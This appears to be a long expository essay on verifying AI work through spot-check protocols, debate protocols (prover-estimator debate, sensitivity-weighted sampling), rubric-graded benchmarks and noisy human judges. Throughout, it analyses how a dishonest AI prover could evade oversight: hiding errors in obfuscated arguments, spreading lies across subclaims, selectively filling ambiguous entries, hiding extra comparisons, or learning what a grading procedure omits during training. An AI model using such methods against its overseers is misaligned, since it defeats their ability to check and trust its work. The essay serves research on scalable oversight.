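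The advantage disappears when the vote is lopsided. At ε = 30 percent, both methods need about 20 judgments. The prover saved hardly any queries in the digit experiment of Guan and colleagues because ε was typically about this high. With adaptive queries, however, a record helps whatever the margin, because without one a verifier might have to obtain the answers to thousands of earlier questions to learn what question 7,000 is.

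The succinct argument reduces the verifier's computing time and communication, but not the number of human judgments needed. A computer can quickly tally most checklists that people could write, although rerunning the procedure is too slow by the standard of a doubly efficient protocol. Even 67 million one-bit answers, the number of guesses in the largest vote of the digit experiment, would fit in about 8 megabytes.

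The argument becomes necessary when the computation between the judgments is too large to repeat. For example, a procedure might use a large AI model to read an archive of millions of pages and turn it into questions for an expert. Rerunning it would take as much computation as the prover's original work. The verifier can't recheck only a random sample of the model's steps, because robustness protects the verdict only against wrong judgments. A single faulty program step, such as a wrong addition in the final count, could reverse the result. The prover would then have to prove the entire computation correct, including every run of the model, which also takes a lot of computation.

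Confidentiality is another reason to keep the succinct argument. In the fitness-for-duty example, the recorded answers describe an employee's health, and the employer may have no right to see them all. With a hash tree, the prover reveals only the entries that the verifier draws, and a physician could check those on the verifier's behalf. The succinct argument would also have to be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing about the rest of the record except that the procedure accepts it.

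## Debate protocols and the sensitivity of each step in an argument

Chen and colleagues' protocols begin with a complete record of the prover's answers to every question in the procedure. Some arguments are too large to record in full. If a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for five levels, the lowest level contains about 9.5 billion judgments. Nobody has to write them all down in a recursive debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI system splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Its opponent picks a subclaim that it thinks has the wrong answer, and the first system splits that one the same way. After five rounds, a person judges one small question.

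If the opposing debater always picks the right step to challenge, the human judge has very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers debaters with unlimited computing power who disagree about the output of a circuit. For a circuit of a billion logic gates, one debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads the 30-bit pointer, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs, 33 bits in all. For real debaters, whose computing power is limited, the hard part is finding the wrong step.

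### An error that neither debater can find

Suppose the question is whether a 2,048-bit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large random primes. Both debaters can quickly tell that it is not prime by running Miller–Rabin, a standard test. A dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, arguing that otherwise it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. The debater splits this range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor.

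Nine of these claims are true and one is false. The opponent knows this, but it can't say which claim is false without knowing roughly where the factor lies. If it could identify the false claim in every round, it would find the factor after about 300 rounds, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. The dishonest debater doesn't know which claim is false either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses factoring to explain this *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a debater can, with little computation, split an easy question into hard subclaims so that nobody, including the debater, can locate the error.

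The opponent could tell the judge that one of the ten claims must be false, without saying which. But a dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, almost any step the judge checks turns out to be right.

The problem first proved important in practice in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally skilled opponent could not locate, and Barnes's team found no reliable way to tell these arguments from honest ones. Barnes concluded that debate can probably verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it could be wrong only if it contained many errors, which is another form of the robustness condition.

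An opponent that cannot find the error can still pick subclaims at random. With q subclaims per step and d levels, it reaches a single hidden error with probability 1/q^d, which is about one in 9.5 billion for 99 subclaims and five levels. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument, but this again requires them to produce an enormous record.

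### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol that gives the opponent an easier task. The prover still splits claims into subclaims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover decides which subclaim to pursue. In the factoring example, the estimator can give each interval a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. To win anything, the prover must pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, which it does not know for any of them.

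A round goes as follows.

1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and a trusted source of randomness draws "true" or "false" for each one accordingly. The aggregator, the agreed rule for combining subclaims, turns these draws into a value for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
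4. The prover gains or loses the difference between this value and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on the direction of its bet.
5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the random draws.

These payments penalize inconsistent estimates. If the estimator gives a claim a probability of 30 percent and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 90 percent, a prover that bet "too low" gains 0.6 of the round's stake on average.

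An estimator can try to defeat a true claim by spreading small errors across many subclaims to hide the inconsistency. ρ-stability limits how well this works. A step in an argument is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most one percentage point in the subclaims can move the claim by at most ρ points, with the limit rising proportionally for larger errors. If ρ is 4, an error of 40 points in the claim requires an error of at least 10 points in some subclaim. The prover moves to that subclaim, and the stake grows by a factor of ρ each round so that the smaller error doesn't reduce the estimator's loss. The estimator can only postpone that loss until the last round, where there are no further subclaims to spread the error across. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the stake in the last round is 1,024 times the stake in the first.

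Completeness, in the version of July 2026, means that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator. This requires every step of its argument to be ρ-stable, and the prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to

(share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

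where η can be as small as the designers like. A prover that lies on a fifth of the questions therefore earns at most about four fifths of what honesty would earn.

The soundness result does not assume that the argument is stable or that anyone can answer the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. A correct argument may lose if it is highly sensitive to its individual steps, but that sensitivity does not help a false argument win.

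The safety guarantee also has weaknesses. It concerns the prover's average earnings over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict on any particular one. The estimator may need computation that grows in proportion to 2^(3q), a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims, and to 1/η². With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest prover earns as little as 1/4,096, so η must be even smaller to distinguish honesty from lying. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that agents trained in such games settled on degenerate strategies instead.

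### The mistake in the first definition of stability

The first version of the prover-estimator paper defined stability incorrectly. It considered only estimators whose *conditional* probabilities (the probability of each subclaim given the outcomes of the earlier ones) were nearly right. The corrected definition requires only the *marginal* probabilities (the overall probability of each subclaim) to be nearly right.

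The difference matters because an estimator can make its errors occur together. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 subclaims are true, and 66 of them are. An estimator could assign a 7.8 percent chance to 17 of the true subclaims, chosen at random, all being false. Each true subclaim is in the chosen group about a quarter of the time, so its estimated probability is only 2 points too low. But if those 17 were false, only 49 of the 99 subclaims would be true and the claim would be false, so the claim's estimated probability is 7.8 points too low.

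The first definition excluded this estimator because, once one subclaim in the group has turned out false, its conditional probabilities for the others are far from correct. If each subclaim had an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, 17 errors among the 66 would almost never occur. A majority vote therefore appeared to make errors die out from one level to the next. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any verdict that can change, because an estimator can always assign a small probability to everything going wrong at once.

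Errors can also occur together without anyone arranging it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making delicate arguments stable by a vote over many independent pieces of evidence, but they acknowledge that the protocol does not check the independence. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* considers pieces of evidence that all rely on the same flawed assumption. Each piece has the same error rate as it would if it were independent, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual, but when one fails they all fail.

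### Sensitivity as a linear program

The corrected definition concerns how far an estimator can move a verdict while keeping its error on each subclaim small. Complexity theorists already had a measure of this, called *fractional block sensitivity*, and the July 2026 version shows that a step is ρ-stable exactly when this measure is at most ρ. From here on, "sensitivity" means fractional block sensitivity.

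Take an aggregator f and a list z of answers to q subclaims. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed, change the verdict f(z). The sensitivity of f at z is the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the constraints are sums. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B:

maximize the sum of all w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i add up to at most 1.

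A liar who wants to overturn the verdict would spread its lies over the blocks in these proportions, so that no single subclaim looks very suspicious. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ:

minimize t₁ + … + t_q, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block, the weights of its subclaims add up to at least 1.

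In the dual, an inspector must divide limited attention among the subclaims so that every way of overturning the verdict receives at least one unit.

For a majority with 66 of 99 answers true, the smallest sensitive blocks are the groups of 17 true answers. The inspector can give each true answer a weight of 1/17 and ignore the 33 false ones, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. The liar can reach the same total by spreading its weight evenly over all groups of 17, so neither side can do better. For a very large majority vote with two thirds of the answers true, the total is 4. In an AND of q true answers, each answer is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is q.

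| Rule for 99 answers | Answers | Verdict | Fewest changes that reverse it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 true | true | 50 | 2.0 |
| Majority | 66 true | true | 17 | 3.9 |
| Majority | 50 true | true | 1 | 50 |
| AND | 99 true | true | 1 | 99 |
| AND | 98 true | false | 1 | 1 |
| Number of true answers must be odd | any | either | 1 | 99 |

The AND with 98 true answers and one false answer has no margin, since changing the false answer reverses its verdict. Its sensitivity is still as low as possible because changing any other single answer leaves the verdict the same, so an inspector knows which answer to check.

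If a procedure is ε-robust, its sensitivity is at most 1/ε. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows this by giving each of the ℓ answers a weight of 1/(εℓ). Reversing the verdict takes more than εℓ changes, so every sensitive block has a total weight above 1, while the weights of all the answers add up to 1/ε. The AND with 98 true answers shows that the converse does not hold. Sensitivity can be low even when robustness is zero, because the inspector may check some answers more closely than others.

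### Sampling subclaims by their weight

Li and colleagues use the inspector's weights to build a simpler debate. In their example, an AI agent has carried out a social science study. One claim in the study is that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The judges would accept this claim if most of the published papers in the field were correct and supported the assumption. The prover states whether each of the 99 papers is correct and supports the assumption, and says that 66 meet both conditions.

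The opponent, here called the challenger, then computes the sensitivity of the majority rule at the prover's stated answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight tᵢ. In the next round, the prover must defend its answer to that subclaim by splitting the subclaim again. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and the prover wins if its answer agrees with the person's.

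Suppose the original claim is false. Correcting all the prover's wrong answers would reverse the verdict, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights add up to at most ρ. The challenger therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and the prover must then defend that false claim in the next round. In the example, at least 17 of the 66 papers that the prover counts as support do not support the assumption, so a random draw finds one of them at least about 26 percent of the time. Over d rounds, the challenger catches the prover with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever the prover does.

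With five levels, 99 subclaims per step and ρ = 4, this chance is 1 in 1,024. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so one expected success takes about a thousand judgments, compared with 9.5 billion at the bottom of the full tree. A thousand debates would catch a false claim about 63 percent of the time, and reaching 99.9 percent would take about 7,100. People may also have to confirm that each split is valid, meaning that the subclaims settle the claim under the agreed rule. Li and colleagues assume this is easy.

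For a majority of 99, a limit of ρ = 4 requires at least 66 true answers, since 65 would give a sensitivity of 4.06. A verifier that requires 60 favorable answers before it relies on random checks applies the same kind of threshold. The limit also rules out the factoring argument. "None of the ten intervals contains a factor" is an AND with a sensitivity of 10, which exceeds the limit, so the prover loses immediately. Cutting the range in half instead has a sensitivity of only 2, but the prover would need about a thousand levels to reach an interval that a person could check. With five levels, it would end up defending a claim about an interval far too large for any person to check.

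This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each question instead of an average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the right estimator depends on the prover's strategy. The challenger also does not need to judge which subclaims are false. For a simple rule such as majority, a short program could compute the weights and make the random draw, so the overseer would not need a second AI system that is honest and as capable as the prover. For an arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims, the linear program could have up to 2^99 − 1 constraints, so the protocol needs a rule whose weights are easy to calculate.

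### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that the factor ρ^d is unavoidable if a checker can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. This holds even if the checker sees the entire tree of subclaims, has an honest challenger's help, can choose each question based on earlier answers, and can exchange any messages with the prover. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers, a checker that gives the right verdict 99 percent of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions.

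The proof uses the liar's weights to show that, however the checker distributes its questions over the bottom of the tree, there is a set of answers that receives at most a fraction 1/ρ^d of those questions and whose reversal changes the final verdict. As in the impossibility proof of Barbara and colleagues, reversing exactly these answers gives a second judge, whom the checker can tell from the first only by asking about one of the reversed answers. With m questions, the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of doing so.

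The exponent comes from nesting. To overturn the top claim, a liar must overturn a sensitive block of its subclaims, and overturning each of those requires overturning a sensitive block one level down. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) studies how such measures behave when functions are nested, and Li and colleagues note that this theory yields the same bound. The theory requires every question at the bottom of the tree to be different. If 99 subclaims all came down to the same question, a single answer would settle them all.

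The bound counts the challenger's and the person's questions together. In principle, a challenger that can predict human judgments could run the thousand debates itself and show the person only one that exposes a false answer. The person would then judge one question, but an overseer would again have to trust that the challenger had searched honestly. Doubly-efficient debate also leaves the judge with one question, but Li and colleagues point out that its running time is still proportional to q^d.

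A better protocol would therefore need something other than blind questioning. Li and colleagues suggest it might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the prover, or some known structure in human judgment.

### What each approach asks of the prover and the task

Robustness and sensitivity give quite different results when an argument has many levels. If every step is a majority vote with 66 of 99 subclaims true, each step has a comfortable margin of about 16 percent. But a liar can overturn the whole five-level argument by changing only 17^5 of the 99^5 judgments at the bottom, or about 0.015 percent. If the prover recorded all 9.5 billion judgments, Chen and colleagues' uniform spot checks would need about 13,400 human judgments to keep the chance of missing a lie at or below 13.5 percent. Li and colleagues' debate would need about 1,800 for the same confidence, because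 the challenger samples only answers that support the verdict.

The prover saves much more work, because it has to state only 99 answers per level, or 495 in a whole debate, instead of producing the full record. But each of the 99 subclaims at the top depends on 96 million judgments, and an honest prover must answer it correctly without working through them all. The commit-and-check protocols don't require this ability, since the prover can run the procedure from the bottom up. Both debate protocols assume that the honest prover can answer its own subclaims. If it can't, it may lose even when its original claim is true.

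This assumption excludes some knowledge that models may well have. An experienced programmer, or a model trained on a lot of code, may correctly sense that a program has a bug without being able to say which of its functions work. A prover in that position has the right answer but no list of subclaims it could defend one by one.

Debate requires less to be specified before it starts. Chen and colleagues need a complete procedure that both sides know beforehand. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, the sides agree beforehand only on the aggregator, and the prover devises the subclaims as the debate proceeds. This suits work such as a research project, where nobody could list all the relevant questions in advance.

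Spot checks and debates also fail in opposite directions when a task is fragile. A spot check is sound only if the task is robust, so an overseer who wrongly assumes robustness will let false claims through. The debates need low sensitivity only for completeness. The challenger measures sensitivity using the prover's stated answers, so a fragile argument loses whether or not it is correct. For an overseer who doesn't know how robust a task is, rejecting some good work is usually the less dangerous mistake. But a prover that keeps losing with correct arguments has a reason to switch to ones that look less fragile, for example by presenting a single piece of evidence in many forms. The debate then protects the overseer only if people notice that splitting the argument this way is invalid.

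The legal contract fails under either approach. "All 5,000 judgments are favorable" has a sensitivity of 5,000. Grouping the clauses into fifty chapters with a hundred judgments each doesn't help, because the sensitivities of 50 at the top level and 100 at the next multiply to 5,000. Li and colleagues consider it natural to exclude such arguments, just as Chen and colleagues consider it natural to assume robustness.

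Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important problems fall into two classes. In mathematical proofs every step matters, but a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Scientific conclusions drawn from noisy evidence need human judgment, but they shouldn't depend on any single piece of evidence, and meta-analysts already test this by leaving out one study at a time. A contract belongs to neither class, because every clause matters and only a person can judge what a clause means.

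## Whether a real task can be written as a fixed procedure

A lawyer who has reviewed hundreds of contracts can list what to check before she sees the next one. But for much of the work people want to give AI systems, nobody has such a list, so the first premise, that the task has a fixed procedure, may fail before we consider robustness.

Li and colleagues give an example of this kind of work, in which an AI agent carries out a social-science study. The instructions are short, perhaps a question and some data sources, but the work has many unstated requirements. For instance, the agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Suppose the question is whether a job-training program raised its participants' earnings, and the agent hands in a paper and the code behind it.

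### Settling the questions in advance or during the debate

In the one-prover protocols, the overseer must decide how to examine the paper before the exchange with the prover begins. Chen and colleagues require only that the procedure have a short description from which a program can generate the whole computation. "Ask these twelve questions about every study the paper cites" would qualify, even if it produces thousands of judgment queries. The procedure can also branch, with one set of questions for a randomized trial and another for a survey.

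The procedure could even include the instruction "ask the judge what else to examine" to address unstated requirements. It would still be fixed, but it would not be robust, because the prover records the judge's answers, and one false answer to that question could steer the rest of the examination away from the flaw.

In Li and colleagues' debate protocol, the prover might split "the program raised earnings" into claims about the data, the comparison group and the statistical model, then split any of these that the challenger picks. Nobody has to foresee these subclaims, and only the aggregator has to be settled beforehand. The aggregator may refuse a split, and the prover then loses. Li and colleagues allow it to refuse even a valid split if people would find the validity hard to confirm.

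Debate therefore replaces one large specification problem with many small ones. If the prover's split leaves out how many subgroups the agent tried, someone has to notice the gap and refuse the split. The challenger can't refuse it for that reason, because the rules only let it show that the split is too sensitive or pick one of the subclaims.

### When every judgment is right and the verdict is wrong

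The protocols are designed to catch errors in carrying out the procedure, such as a prover recording a false answer, skipping a question or announcing the wrong total. But a verdict can also be wrong because the procedure is a poor test of the work, and no protocol described so far protects against that. In the theorems of Chen and colleagues, a claim is true if the procedure accepts it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of both debate and single-prover protocols treat the human judgments as defining what is correct.

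Suppose the job-training program had no effect on anybody. The agent compares participants with non-participants in 200 subgroups, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the comparisons are independent, about ten will give a false alarm, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 28,500. The agent writes its paper about one of these false alarms, an apparent rise in earnings among rural women in their forties.

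The overseer's procedure has 60 questions, such as whether the data match their source and whether the code runs the test that the paper describes. The paper passes if at least 50 answers are yes. The true answer to all 60 is yes. The prover records these answers honestly, every spot check confirms them, and the paper passes. Even ten wrong answers would not change the verdict, a margin of about 17 percent. But the paper's finding is false, and none of the questions covers how many comparisons the agent ran.

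Adding this as a sixty-first question would not help, because 60 favorable answers out of 61 still pass. The overseer would have to let that question alone decide the verdict, and then a single lie would be enough to pass the paper. A better check would ask the judge, for each entry in the agent's log, whether it records a comparison, and fail the paper if more than five do. A dishonest prover would then have to hide at least 195 comparisons. But somebody must first think of the requirement, and must include the log in the material the judge examines, because the paper and the final code may contain no trace of the other 199 comparisons.

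Some claims avoid the difficulty because a complete list of requirements defines them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The speaker and room requirements are on record, and if there are J of them, checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. There is no complete list of requirements for a *good* schedule. Similarly, a proof assistant can check a formal proof exactly, but Zhang and colleagues note that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim somebody wanted to prove.

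### Evidence from rubric-graded benchmarks

Rubrics are the closest thing to fixed procedures that people have written in large numbers for open-ended work. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually yes-or-no and often weighted, that are added up to give a grade. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists ways rubrics fail, including criteria that are missing, aimed at the wrong objective, or so narrow that good work loses points.

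In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. To write the grading rubrics, they split each requirement until they estimated that an expert could check it in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 criteria, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. That author had already done the work being graded, but there is no such person to consult about research that nobody has done yet.

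Medical rubrics are shorter, but there are more of them. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each. *ClinConsensus* also reports that HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. *Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, in which master's and doctoral students wrote 931 criteria for 65 research questions, about 14 per question.

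So people can write long procedures if they are willing to pay for them, but it is less certain that the questions suit the work. *RAR^2* (2026) reports that experts judged 13 to 15 percent of the sampled items from PRBench, a benchmark of professional reasoning, inapplicable to the answer under review. Branching questions might remove some of these items.

Much of the evidence on rubric grading concerns single criteria. Starace and colleagues compared their automated judge with human experts criterion by criterion and obtained an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. On HealthBench, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives a score of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 against physicians, and *MeditronFO* (2026) gives 0.67 for physicians against one another. These scores measure agreement on single judgments, so they could be just as high for a rubric that lacked its most important question.

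Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, came closer to testing the questions themselves. They varied the prompt to have an AI model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored the three answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair.

The rankings from paired choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the rankings from rubric totals. Pooling many lawyers' choices makes the gap look larger than it is for one judgment. A single paired choice favored the better answer 67 percent of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When answers of different quality were compared on a single criterion, they earned the same points about three quarters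 of the time.

This is weaker evidence against rubrics than the correlations suggest. Better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up that reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that whole share were bias, the lawyers' 67 percent would fall to about 56, hardly better than the rubric. But thorough legal work is often longer, so some of the preference for length may be sound judgment. The experts who wrote the rubrics also weren't trying to capture the qualities that the prompts varied, such as nuance and depth of analysis.

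In medicine, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and other physicians grade the answers, which met 34 percent of the grading criteria on average. AI models met 40 to 52 percent on the full benchmark, though under a different grader. Physicians probably leave out much that a checklist rewards, and the criteria all count equally, however serious the omission, so the higher scores don't show that the models are better doctors. Zheng and colleagues used the physicians' average, about 10 criteria out of 30, as the threshold for their main score, and they caution that it is not a standard of clinical safety. An answer could reach it without mentioning a dangerous drug interaction. Choosing the pass mark is therefore part of specifying the procedure, and experts' scores alone aren't enough to determine it.

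Results are mixed on whether breaking a judgment into parts improves agreement with people. In *RubricsTree* (2026), scoring health assistants with a tree of yes-or-no criteria instead of general principles raised agreement with six experts from 0.29 to 0.88. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent benefit. On one dataset, splitting the judgment reduced GPT-4o's rank correlation with people from 0.54 to 0.17, which the researchers suspect was partly because of how they combined the parts.

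The subject being graded may explain some of the disagreement. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement between AI evaluators rose from a correlation of about 0.24 when each wrote its own rubric to about 0.62 when they shared only the names of the dimensions to grade, without criteria. Giving them relevant knowledge increased agreement in education and academic writing but reduced it in literature. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many different rubrics for their papers would be "no less valid". If two valid rubrics give different verdicts on the same work, a protocol can guarantee only that the work passed the rubric the overseer chose.

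### Tasks that nobody can describe

Chen and colleagues leave open how to check a task when the verifier has no description of the computation at all, as may happen when people train an AI system to do something they can't do themselves.

People can sometimes check a task they can't do. Nobody knows a fast way to factor a large number on an ordinary computer, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. The hard cases are tasks like finding the best explanation for a social trend, where people can describe neither how to do the work nor how to tell whether it was done well.

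Without a fixed procedure, it is unclear what a protocol should guarantee, and Chen and colleagues have no definition of a false claim. Li and colleagues instead assume that every claim has a correct answer and that the aggregator connects this answer to the answers for its subclaims. Zhang and colleagues assume that a claim is either true or false, although neither side can look up which, and whoever applies their method must supply a limit on how often a check passes a false claim. Neither approach needs a complete procedure, but somebody still has to know which subclaims or checks are relevant to whether the claim is true.

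Rubrics and debate might make this easier because people often recognize an omission that they would not have listed beforehand. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses models to find such omissions. One model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in a draft rubric. Another model sees only the task and the answer, and lists what is missing. Relevant omissions become new criteria. The finished rubrics agreed 9 percent better with expert-written ones than those from the best competing method. A reviewer who looked for omissions in the job-training paper might well ask how many subgroups the agent had tried. Once found, such a requirement can be reused in later projects. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, about 40 percent of the criteria recur in more than 20 cases. Debate could help further, since a gap is easier to spot in a claim split into four subclaims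 than in a list of 60 questions.

The main reason for doubt is that Tkachenko and colleagues measure success mostly by agreement with rubrics that experts already know how to write. This can't show that their method finds requirements the experts would miss. One of their rules could even remove such a requirement. They delete a criterion if a stronger model's answers pass it clearly less often than a weaker model's, reasonably assuming that the stronger model's answers are better. But some faults may appear only in more capable systems. If only the stronger agent can run 200 comparisons and hide them, the rule would delete the criterion that checks for hidden comparisons.

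Omissions from the procedure also become more dangerous once a model can learn about them. Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agents they test, but still say they can't rule out loopholes. In the one-prover protocols, the prover has to know the procedure, although an overseer could wait to reveal it until the work is finished. That may be enough for a single audit. But in training, the model is rewarded thousands of times based on the same kind of verdict, so it can learn what the procedure omits without ever seeing it.

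One remedy would be to give the challenger in a debate a third move, naming a requirement that the prover's split leaves out. A person would then have to consider one concrete question, which is much easier than confirming that a list is complete. But the challenger would have to know of the requirement and raise it honestly. The overseer would again depend on a second AI system about as capable as the prover, a dependence that the one-prover protocols and Li and colleagues' sampling rule were meant to avoid.

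## Human judgments that vary or share errors

Even a complete procedure depends on the answers people give to its questions. Chen and colleagues assume a judge who never changes her answers, so their verifier rejects a claim over a single mismatch, but people are less consistent. Suppose the engineer who reads the car maker's complaints changes her answer 5 percent of the time when she sees a complaint again. An honest prover that recorded her usual answer to every question would pass 200 spot checks with probability 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500, so the protocol would reject almost every correct claim.

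The prover's mistakes add to the problem, because a real model would have to predict most of the engineer's answers. Even if the engineer were perfectly consistent, a prover that predicted 99 percent of her answers correctly would pass all 200 checks only 13 percent of the time.

### Allowing some mismatches

One repair is a tolerance threshold. The verifier counts the mismatches and rejects the claim only if there are too many. Let ν be the noise, the chance that the judge's fresh answer differs from her usual one. If a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false, the expected share of mismatches is

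ε(1 − ν) + (1 − ε)ν = ν + ε(1 − 2ν).

With 5 percent noise, an honest record produces 5 percent mismatches, and a record with 1 percent false entries produces 5.9 percent. Telling these apart, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, takes about 6,900 checks. If the record has 10,000 entries, the engineer has to redo most of the work. She would accept the record if she found no more than about 375 mismatches, since an honest record would average 345 and one with 1 percent false entries would average 407.

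The test needs far fewer checks if a false claim requires many false entries. If 16 percent of entries must be false, the mismatch rate rises to 19.4 percent and about 50 checks are enough. With 53 checks and at most five mismatches allowed, an honest record fails 4.8 percent of the time and the false one passes 4.0 percent of the time.

| False entries in the record | Checks with no noise | With 5% noise | With 20% noise |
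|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 6,900 | 48,600 |
| 5% | 60 | 350 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 30 | 110 | 530 |
| 16% | 18 | 50 | 215 |

All of these figures are approximate and allow a 5 percent chance of each kind of error.

When the noise is larger than ε, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of checks, whereas without noise it only doubles it. This removes much of the benefit of having a record. When the engineer was perfectly consistent, a record reduced the number of judgments needed to tell 49 percent brake complaints from 51 percent, at a 0.1 percent chance of error, from about 24,000 to 690. With 5 percent noise, the same task takes about 24,300 judgments with a record and 29,500 without one. She can reduce the 24,300 to about 6,500 by rechecking only the recorded yes answers, because those are the only ones worth falsifying in a simple count, but this is still nearly ten times what a consistent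 judge would need.

A threshold also lets a dishonest prover include some false entries. A record with 5 percent false entries passes the 53-check test about 61 percent of the time, so the test is useful only for verdicts that would stay the same with that many false entries. The margin therefore has to be large compared with the noise.

### Asking again after a mismatch

If the engineer's slips are independent of one another, the verifier can correct for them with fewer judgments by having her repeat only the questions where her answer differs from the record. She answers each of those five more times, and the verifier rejects the claim only if at least three of the five new answers to a question also contradict the record. With 5 percent noise and 1 percent false entries, 315 sampled questions are enough to catch the false record 95 percent of the time. An honest record fails about 2 percent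 of the time, and checking it takes about 400 judgments in all, compared with 6,900 under the tolerance threshold.

Debate needs this kind of follow-up even more. In the five-level debate of Li and colleagues with a sensitivity of 4, a debate might expose a false claim only once in 1,024 attempts. If the judge never erred, about 3,100 debates would catch the claim 95 percent of the time. But if the human judge errs 5 percent of the time, an honest prover loses 5 percent of its debates and a dishonest one may lose only 5.09 percent. It would take around 670,000 debates to tell them apart by counting losses. Asking the judge the same final question seven more times after each loss would reduce the total to about 4,400 judgments.

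These savings are hard to obtain with people, because they remember their earlier answers. The verifier of Guan and colleagues can erase the prover's memory of earlier questions by returning it to a saved state, but nobody can do that with an engineer. If she sees the same complaint six times in an afternoon, her later answers will mostly reflect her memory of the first. Other engineers could answer instead, but their disagreements with her would also count as noise.

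### Questions without a settled answer

Repeated questions can't fix the noise if the 5 percent average comes from ambiguous complaints. Suppose the engineer always gives the same answer to 9,000 of the 10,000 complaints, but is equally likely to say yes or no each time she is asked about the other 1,000. Her answers to those differ from a recorded answer half the time, which makes 5 percent overall. Under the rule of asking five more times, an honest record would pass a check of 315 sampled questions only about 0.03 percent of the time.

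The larger problem is that the prover can choose how to fill in the ambiguous entries. Suppose 4,400 of the 9,000 clear complaints are about the brakes. If the engineer judged all 10,000 complaints herself, she would expect to answer yes to about 500 of the ambiguous ones, for a total of 4,900, short of a majority. A prover that records yes for all 1,000 ambiguous complaints reports 5,400. When she rechecks a random sample, 5 percent of her answers differ from the record, the same rate as for an honest prover. More checks do not help, because either answer to an ambiguous question is defensible. The verdict is safe only if it would stay the same however the prover answered all the ambiguous questions.

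The procedure could offer a third answer, "unclear," and count it against the claim. The prover in the example could then claim only 4,400 complaints. However, some correct claims would fail. A collection with 4,900 clear brake complaints and 1,000 ambiguous ones probably has a true majority, but the claim would fail.

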